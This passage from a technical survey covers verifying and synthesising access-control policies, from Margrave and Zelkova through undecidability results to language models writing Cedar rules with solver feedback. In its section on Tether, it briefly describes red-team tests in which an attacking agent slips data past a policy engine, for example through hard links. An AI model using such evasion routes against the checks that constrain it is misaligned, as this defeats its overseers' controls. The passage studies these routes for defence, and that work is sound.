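An organisation that has never written a target may still have the previous version of its rules. Change-impact analysis compares the new rules with that version and lists the requests whose outcome differs. The newly allowed requests are $S_{\text{new}} \setminus S_{\text{old}}$ and the newly refused ones are $S_{\text{old}} \setminus S_{\text{new}}$.

Fisler and colleagues built this into Margrave, a tool for XACML policies, and tried it on the university grades. In the old version, faculty could view and assign both internal and final grades. A careless edit then gave teaching assistants the same rights. Margrave listed eight combinations of role, action and type of grade that only the new version allowed, and four of them involved final grades. A reader who expected the edit to affect only internal grades could spot the error from this list, without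 anyone having written down that assistants must not assign final grades. After a corrected edit, the list contained only changes to assistants' rights over internal grades.

Margrave also lets users prove claims about the difference between two versions of a policy, for example that an edit did not change access to final grades. Such a claim is often easier to write than a full specification of the policy, because the person making an edit usually knows what it should not change.

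The method depends on a reader who knows what the list should contain, and the list never shows a fault present in both versions. The list can also become too long. Margrave's list stays finite because the tool considers only the attribute values that a policy names. A later thesis, *Margrave*, describes an improved version that returns every scenario in which a policy change has consequences. Once rules mention amounts or free text, there may be infinitely many newly allowed requests, and a tool has to summarise them. AWS's comparison, for example, gives one of its four verdicts for each action.

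### Counting what a rule set allows

A policy that is more permissive than another may allow one extra request or a billion. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, measure a policy's permissiveness as the number of requests it allows, $|S|$, using a solver that counts solutions. To compare two policies, *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) counts the requests that only the first allows, $|S_1 \setminus S_2|$, and those that only the second allows, $|S_2 \setminus S_1|$.

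Counting works well when a policy's author knows roughly what the count should be. In one of Eiers and colleagues' examples, a user on an AWS forum wanted to restrict some files to a few people. The suggested policy listed three identities, but one ended in a wildcard. The tool counted $8.39 \times 10^{10}$ matching user IDs of up to 20 characters. Without the wildcard entry, it counted two.

Large totals are harder to interpret. In December 2021 AWS edited a policy for its own support systems and accidentally included permission to read customers' stored files. A bot published the change, users objected, and AWS removed the permission. Eiers and colleagues counted the requests that simplified versions of the policy allow, assuming file names of at most 100 characters:

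| Version | Actions | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 24 | $4.09 \times 10^{138}$ |
| With the accidental permission | 47 | $2.22 \times 10^{205}$ |
| After the fix | 46 | $1.78 \times 10^{205}$ |

Eiers and colleagues describe the accidental permission as raising permissiveness by almost an order of magnitude, but by these figures it adds about 25%. The repaired policy still allows some $10^{66}$ times as many requests as the original, so an alarm based on the total would have gone off for the repaired version too. A count also gives the same weight to reading a setting and reading a customer's file, and it depends on the assumed limit on name length. Their examples allow 66 different characters in a name, so allowing one more character multiplies the number of possible names by 66 even if the rules stay the same. Eiers and colleagues suggest counting only the files or users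 that actually exist when the organisation can list them. In later work, Eiers, Sankaran and Bultan use such counts to guide the repair of overly permissive policies.

*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS's Zelkova treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than $2^{24}$ internet addresses. That is about 16.8 million, the size of the largest block that a single organisation owns. Ordinary SMT solvers can't count that many solutions quickly, so the paper's method groups together addresses that the policy treats alike, tests one address from each group, and adds up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. In the paper's example, a policy admits one user from $2^{25}$ addresses and another from a separate block of $2^{25}$, but a deny statement removes half of the second block. The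 total is $2^{25} + 2^{24}$, or about 50 million, so the policy is public under Zelkova's rule.

### Worst cases and measured times

In theory these problems are hard. Even when all conditions are yes-or-no, deciding whether any request satisfies a formula is NP-complete, and every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of conditions in the worst case. Backes and colleagues classify the problem Zelkova solves, which includes wildcards in text, as PSPACE-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as an NP-complete problem and probably harder. Yet Zelkova answers almost every real question in a fraction of a second, partly because hard patterns are rare. In the experience of Backes and colleagues, whenever no offending request exists, the simple text conditions are enough to prove it.

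Margrave represents a policy as a decision diagram, a branching chart that tests one attribute at a time and merges identical branches. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Fisler and colleagues tested Margrave on the access rules of a working conference-management system with 50 yes-or-no variables, which have about $10^{15}$ combinations. The diagram had 1,268 nodes. Building it took about two seconds on a 2005 computer, and comparing two versions took two milliseconds.

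The time needed to compare firewall rules in pairs grows with the square of the number of rules. Al-Shaer and colleagues measured 20 to 240 milliseconds for 10 to 90 rules in the least favourable arrangement. The surrounding network had a larger effect on running time because the tool must follow every path between parts of the network. Analysing 13 firewalls took up to three minutes. The address-counting method of D'Antoni and colleagues finished within three seconds for 99.999% of 700,000 policies, or all but about seven.

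There can also be many checks, because each floor or ceiling is a separate query. One of Vatsa and colleagues' targets, for software that manages conference reviews, required 79 checks. Running them all would take less than five seconds at the median speeds Torlak measured on Cedar's example applications.

Cedar's restrictions make all the yes-or-no questions in the table decidable. In a language with custom functions, such as CEL, a solver may stop without answering the same questions.

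| Property | Target needed? | Decidable in Cedar? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule never applies | No | Yes | The rule |
| Everything allowed or refused | No | Yes | The actions affected |
| Conflict | No | Yes | A request that matches both rules |
| Shadowing by forbid rules | No | Yes | The permit rule without effect |
| Redundancy | No | Yes | The rule that adds nothing |
| Uncovered request | No | Yes | A request that matches no rule |
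| Runtime error | No | Yes | A request on which a rule fails |
| Containment | Yes, a second rule set | Yes | A proof or a counterexample |
| Equivalence | Yes, a second rule set | Yes, with two queries | A proof or a counterexample |
| Ceiling | Yes | Yes | A request allowed beyond the bound |
| Floor | Yes | Yes | A request wrongly refused |
| Workflow stays possible | Yes | Yes | An allowed request on success, nothing on failure |
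| Change impact | No, but needs the previous version | Yes | Requests with a different outcome, or a summary |
| Permissiveness | No, but a verdict needs a threshold | Yes, once requests have a size limit | A number |

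## Questions that are costly or impossible to settle

A solver can check a claim about a fixed rule set with a single formula, because the claim concerns one request at a time. Once people or programs can alter permissions, the solver has to check whether any series of changes, however long, could lead to an access that nobody intended. It can look for a series of three changes by linking three copies of the formula, one per step, and each further change needs another copy. If it finds no such access, a longer series might still lead to one. Rules that depend on earlier events cause the same difficulty, because the answer to a request then depends on everything that came before it.

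### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an access matrix. The matrix has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects count as objects too. In one example, Sam creates two files and lets Joe run the first and read the second. Without the empty columns for Sam and Joe themselves, the matrix is:

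| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation adds or deletes one right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands have no loops and can't test for the absence of a right. This one lets an owner share a file:

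```
command CONFER_read(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter read into (friend, file)
end
```

A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell of the access matrix that did not already contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak that right. Because owners share files legitimately, the analyst first removes the subjects who could pass on the right but whom the owner trusts not to. The analyst then checks what the remaining subjects could do.

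No algorithm can answer this question for every system. Harrison and colleagues proved this by showing that an access matrix can imitate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that follows a fixed table of instructions to read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops.

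Suppose the tape holds the symbols W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state $q$ and reading the second cell. Four subjects represent the four cells. Each subject has a right over itself named after its cell's symbol, and each owns the next subject, which keeps them in order. The second subject also has a right $q$ over itself, which records the machine's state and position. The instruction "in state $q$, on reading X, write Y, move left and enter state $p$" becomes a command that deletes $q$ and X from the second subject, gives it Y, and gives $p$ to the first. If the machine moves past the last cell, another command creates a fifth subject. The right named after the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm that could always detect leaks would also solve the halting problem.

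Writing a separate algorithm for each system doesn't help either. The machine that the system imitates can be universal, meaning that it runs any program written on its tape. The resulting system has a fixed list of commands, but no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

The question becomes decidable if every command performs only one operation. Such a command can create an object or grant a right, but not both. Commands recognise objects only by the rights attached to them, so a newly created object is almost useless to an attacker, and the search only has to consider sequences of limited length. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) identified an error in the proof, which several textbooks had reproduced. The proof ignored deletions, but under the 1976 definition a right has leaked if someone deletes it and then enters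 it again. The paper also supplied a corrected proof, so the result still holds.

Few real systems fit this restriction, because creating a file and becoming its owner already takes two operations. Sandhu (1992) observed in *The Typed Access Matrix Model* that most practical policies fall into the undecidable cases. Forbidding the creation of new subjects and objects also makes the question decidable, since the matrix then has finitely many possible states. But the problem is still PSPACE-complete, as are Zelkova's wildcard comparisons.

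People can still prove that a particular system is safe. In an example by Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file and nobody starts with the right to read anything. The only command that grants the right to read requires the person granting it to have it already, so no sequence of commands can introduce it. This short argument covers sequences of every length because it relies on an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every command. But no algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every safe system.

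### Who can end up in a role

Many organisations give permissions to roles, such as "cashier", and then assign people to those roles. Large ones divide this work among several administrators, with rules for which roles each may assign or revoke. Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues point out in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that one administrator's changes can interact with another's in unintended ways. The basic question is whether a given user could ever obtain a given role.

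Jha, Li and colleagues, in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, describe a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. Alice manages the basic role of employee, Adam manages loan officers and Andy manages cashiers. For Carl, a cashier, to become a loan officer, Andy has to remove him as a cashier, Alice has to make him an employee again, and Adam can then appoint him. The bank wants every such move to involve at least two administrators. To check this for Bob, a loan officer, the analyst assumes that Alice and Adam do nothing and asks whether Andy alone could make Bob a cashier. Andy can't, because only Adam can remove Bob as a loan officer.

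The set of $n$ roles is fixed here, so a user can have at most $2^n$ combinations of them, and a search through these must end. How long the search takes depends on the administrators' rules. In the table below, a precondition is a requirement that someone already has certain roles before receiving a new one. A requirement that someone does not have a certain role makes the problem as hard as mutually exclusive roles do.

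| Administrators' rules | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and revocation, and some roles exclude others | PSPACE-complete |
| The same without revocation | NP-complete |
| Preconditions and revocation, but no role excludes another | Linear time |
| No preconditions | Polynomial time |

If no role excludes another, gaining a role never prevents a user from gaining others, so a program can find every role the user can reach by adding roles until no more become available. When roles do exclude each other, a user may have to give up one role to gain a second and later recover the first, and the shortest sequence of changes that reaches a target role can be exponentially long. Role assignment in Oracle's database has no preconditions, so it is one of the easy cases.

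Jha and colleagues also timed a standard model checker (a program that explores the states a system can reach) on the harder cases. They built one example with 16 roles and 40 rules in which the forbidden state was at least 22 changes away, and the checker found it in under two seconds. On a random example with 100 roles and 250 rules, the checker had not finished after 30 minutes. Once a preliminary step had discarded the rules that could not affect the answer, 20 rules were left and the checker finished in less than a second. These examples were artificial, but real organisations probably benefit from the same step, because most of their roles are irrelevant to any one question.

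Another way to save time is to search only up to a fixed number of changes, $k$. Any fault this search finds is real, but finding nothing proves there is no fault only if $k$ is at least the diameter of the system, which is the largest number of changes needed to get from any state to any other state reachable from it. The diameter can be enormous. Jayaraman, Tripunitara and colleagues (2013), in *MOHAWK*, describe a tool that calculates a safe upper limit for the diameter and then lowers it by examining how the roles depend on each other. The search can then stop early and still prove that no error exists. *Security Analysis of Role-based Access Control through Program Verification* avoids the bound by converting the policy into a simplified program and proving that program safe. Simplification usually has the opposite weakness of raising false alarms about sequences of changes that the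 real rules would not allow.

### Rules written as ordinary programs

The halting problem also explains why no tool can fully analyse rules written in a language such as Python, even if nobody ever changes them. Consider this rule:

```
def allow(request):
    return stops_within(program, request.steps)
```

The function `stops_within` runs a fixed program for the number of steps given in the request and returns whether the program has finished, so every request gets an answer in finite time. But the rule allows some request only if the program eventually stops, so a tool that could always determine whether such a rule ever allows anything would solve the halting problem.

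Analysts can still prove properties of many individual programs, or run a bounded search. But if the search tries every value up to a million steps and finds no allowed request, the program might still stop at step 1,000,001.

Cedar's designers restricted their language for this reason. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, does the same for MasuGate, a system that controls agents sharing budgets and stock. Its rules can read only registered facts, such as a team's spending, and cannot call other code or loop over unlimited data. Before deciding a request, MasuGate can therefore list every fact the decision might depend on.

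### Rules about earlier events

InfoQ (2026) explains that Cedar gives the same answer whenever it receives the same request with the same data. Dogwood, a language from AWS, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier events. AWS gives the example of a rule that lets an agent transfer money only to an account whose balance it has looked up within the past hour.

Suppose a company wants "no payment after a failed audit". A program can enforce this without storing the whole history by keeping one yes-or-no value $b$, which starts as false and becomes true when an audit fails, and allowing a payment only while $b$ is false. To prove that the requirement holds for histories of any length, a solver needs to check three facts about single steps: a failed audit makes $b$ true, no action makes it false again, and the rule refuses every payment while it is true. If someone adds a command that resets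 $b$ when a later audit passes, the second check fails. The original wording doesn't settle whether this is a fault or the company meant "until the next successful audit".

In ordinary Cedar, the application has to keep $b$ and supply it with each request, as it does with a total of past payments, so a proof about the rules doesn't establish that the application sets $b$ correctly.

A running total works in a similar way. If $T$ is the amount spent so far and $L$ the limit, the rule allows a payment $a$ only if $T + a \le L$, and the new total is then $T + a$. The total therefore stays within the limit after any number of payments, provided they happen one after another. A limit on the last 24 hours takes more work, because the program must store the time of each payment. Numbers can also make the problem undecidable again, because a system with only two unbounded counters that it can raise,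 lower and compare with zero can simulate any Turing machine.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proves facts of this kind about a policy engine for agents that run commands on a computer. The engine runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command reads, writes and sends, and keeps the results only if the policy allows them. It also attaches labels such as "public" or "sensitive" to files and to whatever the agent has read. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the upload command. The engine allows the first upload and refuses the second, because copying gave the report the inventory's label. The label would also survive a chain of temporary files. According to Sistla and colleagues, rules that look only at past events can trace such a chain for only a fixed number of steps.

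Their proofs are in Lean, the proof assistant that Cedar's developers also use. Four theorems apply to every policy in Tether's language:

- If one rule refuses an action, adding more rules can't make the policy allow it.
- No other rule can override a sub-policy that the author has marked as required.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- An action that the policy refuses leaves all labels and privileges unchanged.

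Seven further invariants concern the 24-rule test policy and hold for any starting state and any sequence of actions. For example, data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machines, and an agent that has read untrusted data can't gain administrator privileges. A language model wrote the proofs, but this doesn't weaken them because Lean checks every step. The method is possible despite undecidability because it doesn't promise an answer for every policy. The model looks for a proof or for a sequence of actions that breaks the claim, and it may find neither.

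The theorems are about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Software has to infer these from the operating system's records, and Sistla and colleagues tested that software but did not prove it correct. An attacking agent initially succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because the software missed hard links (second names for the same file). Three rounds of repairs reduced the rate to zero. On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, which excluded database queries, background processes and attacks that only someone reading the content could recognise. It also stopped 4.7% of harmless runs. Some of these false alarms occurred when agents searched a whole disk for a word, which opens every file, including the secret ones.

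An enforcement point of this kind also can't guarantee that something will happen. It can stop a forbidden payment, but it can't enforce "every customer eventually receives the refund", because at any moment the refund might still be on its way. It can't fully enforce a requirement that compares several possible runs, such as "the secret has no influence on what an outsider sees".

### Two payments and one budget

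Tether's invariants describe one ordered sequence of actions, but when several agents work at once, their checks can overlap. Suppose a rule allows a payment if it is no larger than the amount left in a team's budget. The team has 100 left, and two agents each request a payment of 60.

| Step | Request A | Request B | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 100 and passes | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 and passes | 100 |
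| 3 | Pays 60 | | 40 |
| 4 | | Pays 60 | −20 |

Both decisions were correct for the figure the rule received. A proof that the rule never allows a payment above that figure remains valid, yet the team has overspent by 20. Peng calls this stale authorization, meaning that the system acts on a permission after the facts behind it have changed. A database may not detect the conflict if the two payments come from different accounts, because they change different records.

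MasuGate is designed to provide what Peng calls policy-state serializability. Overlapping requests must produce the same result as handling them one at a time in some order, with each checked against the state just before it takes effect. In that order, a request that began after another had finished must come later. Whichever of the two payments above goes first, only 40 is left for the second, so the rule blocks it.

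To achieve this, each rule and each action declares the shared facts it reads or changes, such as "budget of the research team". MasuGate locks those facts from the moment it evaluates the rule until the payment is complete. Requests that involve other teams continue meanwhile. Peng proves that the property holds if the declarations are complete and every change to the shared facts goes through MasuGate. The guarantee therefore does not cover a script that writes directly to the database.

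In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget that covered 50. Cedar, which received the total as ordinary request data, let through about 81 on average, and a simple check without locking let through about 79. Better rules would not have prevented this, because the overspending came from the gap between approving a request and deducting it from the budget. MasuGate and a single lock on the entire system each let through exactly 50. MasuGate was faster than the single lock when each request involved 10 milliseconds of work, completing 86 operations a second compared with 53, but slightly slower when there was no such work.

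Human approval makes the gap much longer. If A's payment waits for a manager while B's goes through, the approval arrives when only 40 is left. MasuGate can then check again and refuse A, which keeps spending within the budget but wastes the manager's decision. The alternative is to reserve A's 60 when the wait begins. In a test designed to provoke such conflicts, checking again invalidated every pending approval, while reserving the money preserved them all. However, reserving A's 60 means that B is refused immediately, even if the manager later rejects A.

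### An argument from incompressible data

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verifying policy compliance has a more basic limit, whatever the rule language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. A million random coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print it.

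Let $x$ encode an input, an AI system's output and a policy, and let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies with the policy. The verifier is a formal system $T$ that proves only true statements and whose proofs a program can list one by one. The theorem is that, for every sufficiently large $n$, $T$ cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x) \land K(x) > n.$$

The proof assumes that, for arbitrarily large $n$, $T$ can prove that some specific $x$ has complexity greater than $n$. A program could then search $T$'s proofs until it found one of this form, and print the $x$ that the proof mentions. The program needs to contain only a description of $T$ and the number $n$, so its length is at most $c_T + O(\log n)$, where $c_T$ is a constant that depends on $T$. For large $n$ this is less than $n$, so the program would print an $x$ whose complexity is supposedly greater than the program's own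 length, which is a contradiction.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't depend on the policy. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that a formal system can't prove $K(x) > n$ once $n$ is large enough, and adding $P(x)$ to an unprovable statement doesn't make it provable. Certifying compliance requires a proof of $P(x)$ alone, so the theorem doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. For example, a $200 refund with a million random characters in its comment field is extremely complex, but a verifier can certify that it complies with the policy "refunds must be below $500" by comparing 200 with 500. Whenever a program can calculate whether a case complies, a record of that calculation serves as the proof.

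No verifier can work for every conceivable policy. If a policy may require that "the program in this message never stops", a verifier that certified every compliant case and no others would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Checks on a fixed schema, with a language as restricted as Cedar's, don't encounter this obstacle. When a solver proves that every refund below $200 is also below $500, the proof covers all refunds, including those with incompressible comments.

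Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. A fixed verifier would have to check those proofs, so if the conclusion about fixed verifiers were right, this remedy would fail in the same complex cases.

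## Rules written by models, before and after solver feedback

Cedar's restrictions avoid these limits, so a solver can check whether a language model's rules are correct once someone supplies a target. Zhou and colleagues tested two large models this way in September 2026. Nearly all the Cedar these models wrote was valid, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got only 33.60% of the 375 requirements right and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 30.67%. Each model ran at its highest setting and had one attempt per requirement, with no feedback. Newer models may do better.

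### Where single attempts go wrong

A rule set counts as incorrect if it fails any check. The target for the finance-manager requirement has five checks: two floors, two ceilings and a workflow check. The version with a separate rule for the corporate network fails only the ceiling that bars payments outside business hours. Near misses like this were common, and the incorrect rule sets from Astra and Opus passed more than half of their checks on average.

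The errors also tended to allow too much access rather than too little. Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for excess access and 20.3% of the checks for wrongful refusals, while Opus failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively.

The requirements come from CedarInstruct, a data set that Zhou and colleagues built for training and testing. They started with 44 handwritten outlines of application domains, such as invoice approval, each listing the domain's roles, resources and actions. A program sampled combinations of rules from these outlines, such as a rule that the person who approves an invoice must not have created it. GPT-5.5 turned each combination into prose. AutoCedar, a system by Vatsa and colleagues, then produced a schema, a target and a rule set that passes the target. This gave 5,800 requirements, with an average of nearly eight checks each. Most concern a single action, and none needs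 a running total or a full history of earlier events.

The solver can't check whether a target matches the written requirements, and people reviewed only a sample of the targets. Some failed answers may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. GPT-5.5's results may be a sign of this. It wrote valid Cedar in 82.93% of cases, less often than the two newer models, but 46% of its valid rule sets were correct, compared with about a third of theirs. Zhou and colleagues leave GPT-5.5 out of their comparison because it helped build the data, and its rules may match the targets more often because both reflect the same interpretation of the requirements.

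Single attempts also did badly in Rego, another policy language. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy had a model translate 372 sentences into Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the results compiled, met the style rules and passed their tests. The staged pipeline raised this to 50.3%. Some of the faulty code compiles without warning. For 62.5% of the sentences that prohibit something, the single prompt produced an incorrect prohibition. A typical one refuses by default but has no rule that explicitly denies the action, so another rule can still allow it. For 60% of the sentences that limit access to an owner, the code left out the ownership condition.

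### Training a small model on the solver's verdicts

Zhou and colleagues wanted a small open model to write correct Cedar without a solver's help. They chose Qwen3.5-9B, which has nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained it with their two-stage method, RAISE.

In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce rule sets that passed all their checks, using 4,386 requirements, each paired with one rule set. This stage brought most of the improvement. Even with a detailed prompt, the untrained model wrote valid Cedar in 45.07% of cases and correct Cedar in 2.67%. After training, it wrote valid Cedar in 99.20% of cases and correct Cedar in 42.93%. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, went from 28.80% correct to 46.40%. Before training, about 36% of the larger model's valid rule sets were already correct, a slightly higher share than Astra's,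 so it probably learned mainly how to write valid Cedar. The smaller model's valid rule sets had rarely been correct, so it probably learned some of the reasoning as well. Another round of training on the same examples did not help.

The second stage is reinforcement learning on 1,039 other requirements. The model writes eight rule sets for each one. The solver gives a rule set a reward of 1 if it passes every check and 0 if it doesn't, and training then makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. The size of the push for attempt $k$ is its advantage,

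$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s + \delta},$$

where $r_k$ is its reward, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of the eight attempts pass, each of those two gets an advantage of about 1.62 and each failure gets about −0.54. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that requirement. This happened in 38.57% of the groups that the 9B model produced, so the model learned nothing from the requirements it found hardest.

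The most successful version of RAISE uses the solver's explanations in these cases. It selects the checks that attempts failed most often, up to four. For each check, it creates a new prompt that adds a description of the check and, if the solver found one, a counterexample. The model then writes eight more rule sets, divided among these prompts. A new attempt gets a reward only if it passes the whole target, so one that fixes a fault but causes another gets none.

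In normal use, however, the model will have no such hint. Training therefore adjusts the credit for each token (a word or part of a word) by the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, g, o_{<t})}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the model assigns to token $o_t$ given only the original prompt $q$ and its own earlier tokens $o_{<t}$. The denominator is the token's probability when the model wrote it with the hint $g$. A token with probability 0.3 without the hint and 0.9 with it gets a third of the credit. The model therefore gains little from an answer it was very unlikely to produce without the hint.

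After this stage, the 9B model solved 176 of the 375 test requirements (46.93%), compared with 161 after the first stage, 126 for Astra and 115 for Opus. With the hints but without the adjustment for them, it reached 44.27%. Zhou and colleagues also tried five other ways of learning from the solver, and all finished within 0.8 percentage points of the first stage's result. Two of the five supplied the same descriptions of failed checks, so the descriptions alone were not enough to produce the improvement. The evidence for the winning method is thin, since it solved only 12 more requirements than the best of the other five and each method was trained only once.

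The lead over Astra and Opus should also be read with caution, because the test requirements, though new, came from the same 44 outlines and the same software as the training data. The small model had seen thousands of examples of how that software interprets a requirement, while the large ones had seen none. CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that Vatsa and colleagues built separately, is a better test of whether the training carries over to other tasks. The 9B model improved from zero to 43.44% on it, but Zhou and colleagues did not test Astra or Opus there.

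Training worked best on requirements for a single organisation. Zhou and colleagues wrote 1,408 more requirements for an imaginary organisation with a fixed schema and six actions, such as sharing or approving a document. After the first stage of RAISE, the 9B model solved 7.81% of the 256 test cases. Training on 1,024 of the organisation's other cases raised this to 94.92%. A real organisation could probably benefit too, but it would first need about a thousand requirements with targets it trusted.

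### Returning the counterexample

The solver's explanations can also help while a model is writing. When Zhou and colleagues showed the 9B model its failed checks and counterexamples after the first stage of training, one round of repair raised its success rate from 42.93% to 64.00%, and a second raised it to 67.73%. When they told it only that it had failed, its second attempt reached 45.33%. The 27B model reached 73.60% after one round of repair, and 50.40% when told only that it had failed. These gains are much larger than those from reinforcement learning, but they require a solver and a finished target for every rule. The feedback also comes from the same target that is used to grade the answer, so the gains measure progress towards that target, which may be wrong.

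Programmers used this kind of loop long before language models, under the name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A generator proposes a candidate and a verifier checks it. If the check fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the generator tries again. A classical generator keeps every counterexample as a constraint. If $H_i$ is the set of candidates that remain after $i$ counterexamples, and the next one is a request $x$ whose correct answer is $a$, then

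$$H_{i+1} = \{\,P \in H_i : P(x) = a\,\}.$$

The set can only shrink. A refuted candidate never returns, and if there were finitely many candidates at the start, the search must end.

A language model keeps no such set. It reads the counterexamples as part of its prompt and writes another answer, and nothing prevents that answer from repeating an old mistake. The finance-manager rules show how this could happen:

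| Attempt | A finance manager may pay when | Counterexample | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it is business hours and the invoice is approved, or the request comes from the corporate network | A payment from the network at night | Tighten |
| 2 | it is business hours and the invoice is approved | A refused daytime payment from the network, for an unapproved invoice | Loosen |
| 3 | the same as attempt 1 | The same as attempt 1 | Tighten |

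The model deletes the network rule to fix the first fault and restores it to fix the second. A classical generator would have to satisfy both counterexamples at once, so it could not produce either version. The correct rule, which requires business hours in every case, satisfies both.

AutoCedar is designed to limit such repetition. When a candidate fails, ordinary software assembles what Vatsa and colleagues call a repair packet, which contains the failed check, any counterexample, the candidate's relevant rules and a direction. The direction is "tighten" for a failed ceiling, "loosen" for a failed floor and "expand" for a failed workflow check. It matters because a model told only "check failed" may loosen rules that already allow too much. The software also records earlier candidates and warns the model when it starts repeating them. It checks every new candidate against the full target,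 which the model cannot change. By default, it returns no rule set if 20 attempts fail.

In one run on the requirements for conference-management software, the first candidate blocked reviewers from reading their own submitted reviews. The packet listed a failed floor and the direction "loosen", and the second candidate passed every check.

CedarBench tests this loop in isolation, because every task comes with a schema and a target. Of its 221 tasks, 79 alter one of Cedar's official examples, for instance by adding a role, and people wrote the other 142 for situations such as emergency access or temporary permissions. AutoCedar solved all 221 with GPT-5.5 at a low effort setting, averaging 1.67 attempts and about four cents per task. It also solved all of them with Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5, averaging 2.51 attempts but less than two cents per task.

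To find out which parts of the feedback mattered, Vatsa and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 100 of the tasks under four conditions:

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Average violations left |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and description, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| Schema and target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| The verifier's own messages, repeated attempts | 94 | 0.10 |
| AutoCedar's full repair packets, repeated attempts | 100 | 0.00 |

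Showing the model the target in advance didn't increase the number of tasks solved, though the rules that failed came much closer to the target. The verifier's plain messages accounted for most of the gain, and with repair packets the model solved the last six tasks at almost the same cost. Six tasks is a small margin when the system's output varies from run to run, so the evidence for returning counterexamples is stronger than the evidence for presenting them as repair packets.

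The first row also suggests that single-attempt success rates depend as much on the benchmark as on the model. GPT-5.5 solved 85% of these tasks in one attempt but only 38.13% of CedarInstruct's, even though it ran at a higher effort setting on CedarInstruct.

### What the rules are checked against

Amazon's AgentCore converts plain language to Cedar rules using a similar loop, but with much less information about what the rules should do. As AWS describes it, software builds a schema from the descriptions of an agent's tools, and Cedar's validator rejects rules that mention tools or parameters that do not exist. A solver then looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions, and its findings guide the corrections. When an administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, another analysis checks the whole rule set and blocks the operation if it finds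 problems such as conflicting or redundant rules. None of these checks uses a formal statement of what the administrator asked for, so the faulty finance-manager rules would pass. AWS says the loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

PACE, the firewall system by Samdaliri and Yao, adds a few facts about the organisation through its lists of essential services and trusted addresses. It also imposes five fixed conditions, which rule out contradictions and similar faults, limit the depth of chains of dependent rules, and require that an earlier verified version be available to restore. The verifier rejected 37 rules, 23 for breaking the limits on services and addresses and 14 for belonging to chains that were too deep. PACE can return these violations to the model, but the published results come from first attempts. The part that would enforce the rules has not been built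 yet.

Samdaliri and Yao also argue that rule sets which pass separately remain safe when combined, so an update would need no full recheck. Their theorem assumes that each condition carries over to the combined rules, which isn't true of the ban on contradictions. One rule set may allow traffic to an address while another blocks it at the same priority, so combining them creates a contradiction that neither set contains.

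A more direct way to state what someone wants is to list requests with the correct decision for each. Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025) use such lists in *CloudFix* to repair policies in AWS's older access language. They collected 282 faulty policies from an AWS user forum. For each wrong decision, a solver tests the policy's statements one at a time to find the cause. The cause may be an allow statement that admits the request by itself, or a deny statement that blocks the request even when everything else is allowed. If the solver finds neither, the policy refused the request by default because no statement covered it.

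This diagnosis helped considerably with short lists. When the list contained ten requests, CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, fully repaired 84.0% of the policies within five attempts, compared with 48.2% when it received only the policy and the list. With 50 requests, it repaired 2.5% with the diagnosis and none without it. In the worst failures, the model dropped conditions, replaced the user's identity with an invented one, or repeatedly produced the same kind of invalid file. A current model would probably handle longer lists, but a repaired policy can answer every listed request correctly and still open an unlisted file to everybody. Hall and colleagues also generated the lists from the policies and reversed some of the answers at random, so the lists did not represent anyone's wishes.

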